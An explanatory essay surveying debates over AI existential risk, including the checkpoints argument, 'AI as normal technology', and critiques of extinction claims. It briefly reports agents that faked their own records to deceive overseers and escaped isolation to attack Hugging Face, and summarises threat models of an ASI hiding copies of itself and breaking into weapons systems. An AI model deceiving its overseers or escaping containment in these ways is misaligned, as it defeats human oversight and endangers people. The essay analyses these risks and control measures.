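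Fear of AI might also crowd out worries unrelated to AI. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, accept that ASI is possible but think people may worry about it too much. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats. Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, is charismatic, while climate change is not. According to the psychologist Elke Weber, people have a "finite pool of worry", so a threat with a good story may use up concern that a duller one deserves.

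Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that worry about one AI risk does not displace worry about another, but they do not settle whether it displaces worry about climate change. If people worry most about threats with a villain, they will probably worry too little about gradual disempowerment, which has none. A frightening film is not evidence for or against the danger being real.

### Would ordinary precautions be enough?

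Swoboda and colleagues examine two further arguments that superintelligence needs little special attention, even though AI could be very dangerous. According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only through familiar failings such as haste, greed and carelessness. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct those failings, and doing so would also prevent an AI catastrophe.

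They reply that the argument about human frailty is either empty or incomplete. If frailty includes every mistake that could lead to a disaster, the argument applies to any accident with any technology and gives no guidance. If it means particular mistakes, somebody has to study extreme scenarios to find out which mistakes matter. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough, given that leading experts disagree so widely about AI that at least one camp must be badly wrong.

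The July attack illustrates both sides. OpenAI set impossible tasks by mistake and resumed testing days after it found the agents' first message board. A cautious engineer with no interest in superintelligence might have objected. But an engineer would be unlikely to think to check whether agents were faking their own records unless someone had already studied how AI deceives its overseers.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the checkpoints argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They grant that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction, but expect people to have many chances to prevent it. A superintelligence would need people until machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. People also decide whether to let AI control weapons and how many data centres to build. They conclude that AI extinction deserves some research but should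 not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

They also deny that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. Three quarters of all species died out, many of them more intelligent than plants. This shows that intelligence does not decide which species survive, but also that one form of life can destroy others without hostility, as a side effect of its own growth. The π machine would kill people in the same way.

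Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so improbable. The comparison holds only if extinction from AI is also very improbable. A researcher who puts the probability at 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, can justify making it a priority without assuming an infinite loss.

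Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because they think an ASI could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from defining an ASI as better than people at everything, so it describes what such a machine could do without showing how likely anyone is to build one.

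They think the checkpoint before anyone builds an ASI is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI paused training after the attack and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently stop at a checkpoint, though these stops were short and voluntary, and OpenAI's came after the damage.

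### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University offer a rival view of the whole subject. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

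They argue that benchmarks overstate how fast AI will change the economy, because a good test score doesn't make an AI a useful product. An AI that passes a law exam, for example, has not shown that it can run a legal practice. They also argue that regulation and the need for safety slow AI's spread further, especially in risky work.

*AI as Normal Technology* then separates intelligence from power. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, mainly because they have better tools rather than better brains. AI is one of those tools. On this view, whether an ASI would outwit unaided humans is the wrong question, because the humans would have powerful AI too. A summary of the paper says its authors consider "superintelligence" incoherent once capability and power are separated.

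They also think people have many ways to control AI besides aligning it. Companies can audit and monitor it, give each system only the access it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. If these precautions work about as well as in other industries, a system with bad goals would be a manageable hazard rather than an existential threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures would make things "much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would give those companies a great deal of power and make a failure at one of them more harmful.

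The strength of that warning depends on how likely AI is to be normal. Suppose a ban would leave society 10 points worse off if AI is normal and 100 points better off if it is not. If *p* is the chance that AI is not normal, the ban is worthwhile when 100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who puts *p* at 5% should oppose the ban, and someone who puts it at 25% should support it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor treat better information as a policy goal in its own right.

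Events since 2025 have supported part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. AI's abilities have grown much faster than most forecasters expected, but its effect on total employment has been hard to find. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers not to adopt their view just because one new model was disappointing, and by the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it.

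The 2026 version of the view makes an explicit exception for a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

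Narayanan also commented on a chart of how much of its own work Anthropic has automated. At software companies where AI began to write nearly all the code, many teams released software only moderately faster and still needed engineers. Narayanan expects something similar in research, because people would still do the work between tasks, and nobody can specify that work precisely. Another reason to doubt a large speedup is that science as a whole has slowed by most measures, even though individual scientists have become more productive. If everyone relies on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

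METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic does not refute this, since it concerns well-specified tasks, but it makes the exception more pressing. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to oversee the work, and warns that control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without them. Narayanan would rather regulate that loop than computing power. Amodei, who takes extinction much more seriously, also wants limits on using new models to build their successors, so the two camps are closer on this measure than their slogans suggest.

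The argument's main weakness is that slow adoption protects the economy better than it protects against an escape. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but the company that builds it uses it from the first day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not widely used products, and they got past the isolation meant to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that other industries have also had bad accidents and then improved their controls. That answer is reasonable as long as every accident leaves people able to make the improvements.

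*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular partly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its success, but it does not count against its reasoning. A more useful way to locate the disagreement comes from Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions:

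- AI will do most AI research within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- This will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at almost everything.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

Each prediction includes both a direction of change and a speed. Someone can accept all three directions and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that factories, courts and hospitals will change slowly.

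### Are the arguments themselves unsound?

Westerstrand and colleagues think the argument that AI could cause human extinction fails, whatever its effects on public attention. They judge it by three standards from Jürgen Habermas: a claim should be true, sincerely meant, and right by the norms that apply. They find problems on all three counts and fear that talk of extinction turns AI development into a strategic game that serves the economic interests of a few.

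They also question whether the threat claim is true. They argue that intelligence is not just a product of matter, so AGI might be impossible. They quote the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett, who observe that a legal system consists of laws, not matter, so physics cannot explain it. The same may be true of a mind. But the threat claim concerns what a machine does, and an agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it has a mind.

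Sincerity is a useful standard for judging testimony. If an executive says that AI may kill everyone, it makes sense to ask what the executive gains by saying so. Sincerity is a much less useful standard for judging an argument like Carlsmith's, because readers can check each premise without trusting the author.

Bareis and colleagues studied how academic papers argue that AI poses an existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers not mainly about existential risk from AI, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

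Many papers on AI risk compare AI with people in games and exams, then treat success there as a sign of general ability. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how. Others calculate the chance of disaster more precisely than the evidence supports. For example, one estimates that language agents could reduce the risk from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Almost none discuss chips, money, ownership or politics, although nobody can build an ASI without them.

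A rare exception compares the economy to a superintelligence. It describes a corporate market whose only goal is a return on capital, and which already manipulates people better than any person could. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry about institutions that stop serving people, but Bareis and colleagues found little work of this kind in the journals.

The criticism about consciousness is fair for papers that rely on it, but it does not apply to MIRI or Carlsmith, whose arguments do not require machines to feel anything. The complaint about missing economics and politics is more serious, though it applies less to work outside the two databases, where Carlsmith discusses commercial incentives and Amodei discusses chip exports. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some views and that critics of the extinction scenario seem to publish elsewhere. Some of the scenario's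 strongest defenders also publish outside the two databases.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. Finding weak arguments for a danger in 81 papers gives readers less reason to believe in it, but does not show that it is unlikely.

Their checklist is more useful than the verdict. Readers can use it to check, among other things, whether an author slides from discussing today's AI to discussing AGI, assumes that growth will be exponential, ignores who owns the infrastructure, or has a personal or financial interest in the subject. METR's assessment of Anthropic does fairly well by these standards, although Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

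The language of superintelligence can also serve political ends. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sinha reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it, wins. He used the term to urge developers to hurry, unlike those who use it to warn of extinction and want developers to be careful.

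### How does the popular wording compare?

| Popular wording | Closest wording in the research | How researchers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| ASI will "destroy the species" | AI might escape control, with outcomes as severe as extinction | Some assert it, official reviews qualify it, and some sceptics reject it |
| ASI will "replace human essence" | AI may weaken people's autonomy, skills and relationships | Empirical researchers restate it, and some philosophers and theologians defend a version of it |
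| We must "align now" | Prepare now, with several kinds of safeguard | Many accept an early start, but few think alignment alone is enough |

MIRI comes closest to asserting outright that artificial superintelligence is an existential threat, if companies build it with anything like present methods. Bengio and colleagues write only that some experts give credence to extinction. Richards and colleagues call it possible but extremely unlikely. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport rejects the premise and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build such a machine. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert said the top misconception is that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that accumulate. The popular claim omits both these slower harms and the qualifier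 "might".

The second phrase has a famous precedent in a 2023 letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Empirical researchers seldom write about an essence, because they would not know how to measure one. Bengio and colleagues write instead about autonomy, which they divide into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity if their values are their own rather than the result of manipulation, and agency if they can act on those values. Both depend on competence, such as the ability to understand a choice and plan.

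This restatement turns one vague fear into several that researchers can study. For example, a survey could find that people still make choices but that a chatbot has shaped what they want, which would be a loss of authenticity without a loss of agency. But the restatement leaves out the Vatican's view that a person has full dignity even without any of these abilities. No test of competence could show whether an ASI had led people to forget that.

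"Align now" is the hardest claim to find in the research because it combines a method with a deadline. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," much like Collingridge's, in which governments must act on little evidence or risk acting too late. They say that managing loss of control could require a lot of advance preparation, which supports starting now. But they also describe alignment as an unsolved scientific problem, so it could not be completed now.

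They recommend layers of protection because any single safeguard may fail. Alignment is one layer, along with monitoring, limits on what AI can access, and a society that can recover from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into the other layers. Richards and colleagues, who do not want extinction risk to be a global priority, still support research on detecting manipulation and giving AI a sense of ethics, because it would help people soon.

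The popular phrase "aligning digital technology with human values" also covers far more technology than the research does. Bengio and colleagues review only general-purpose AI, so their review does not support aligning all digital technology at once. The case for changing a video site, for example, has to rest on the effects the site already has on its users.
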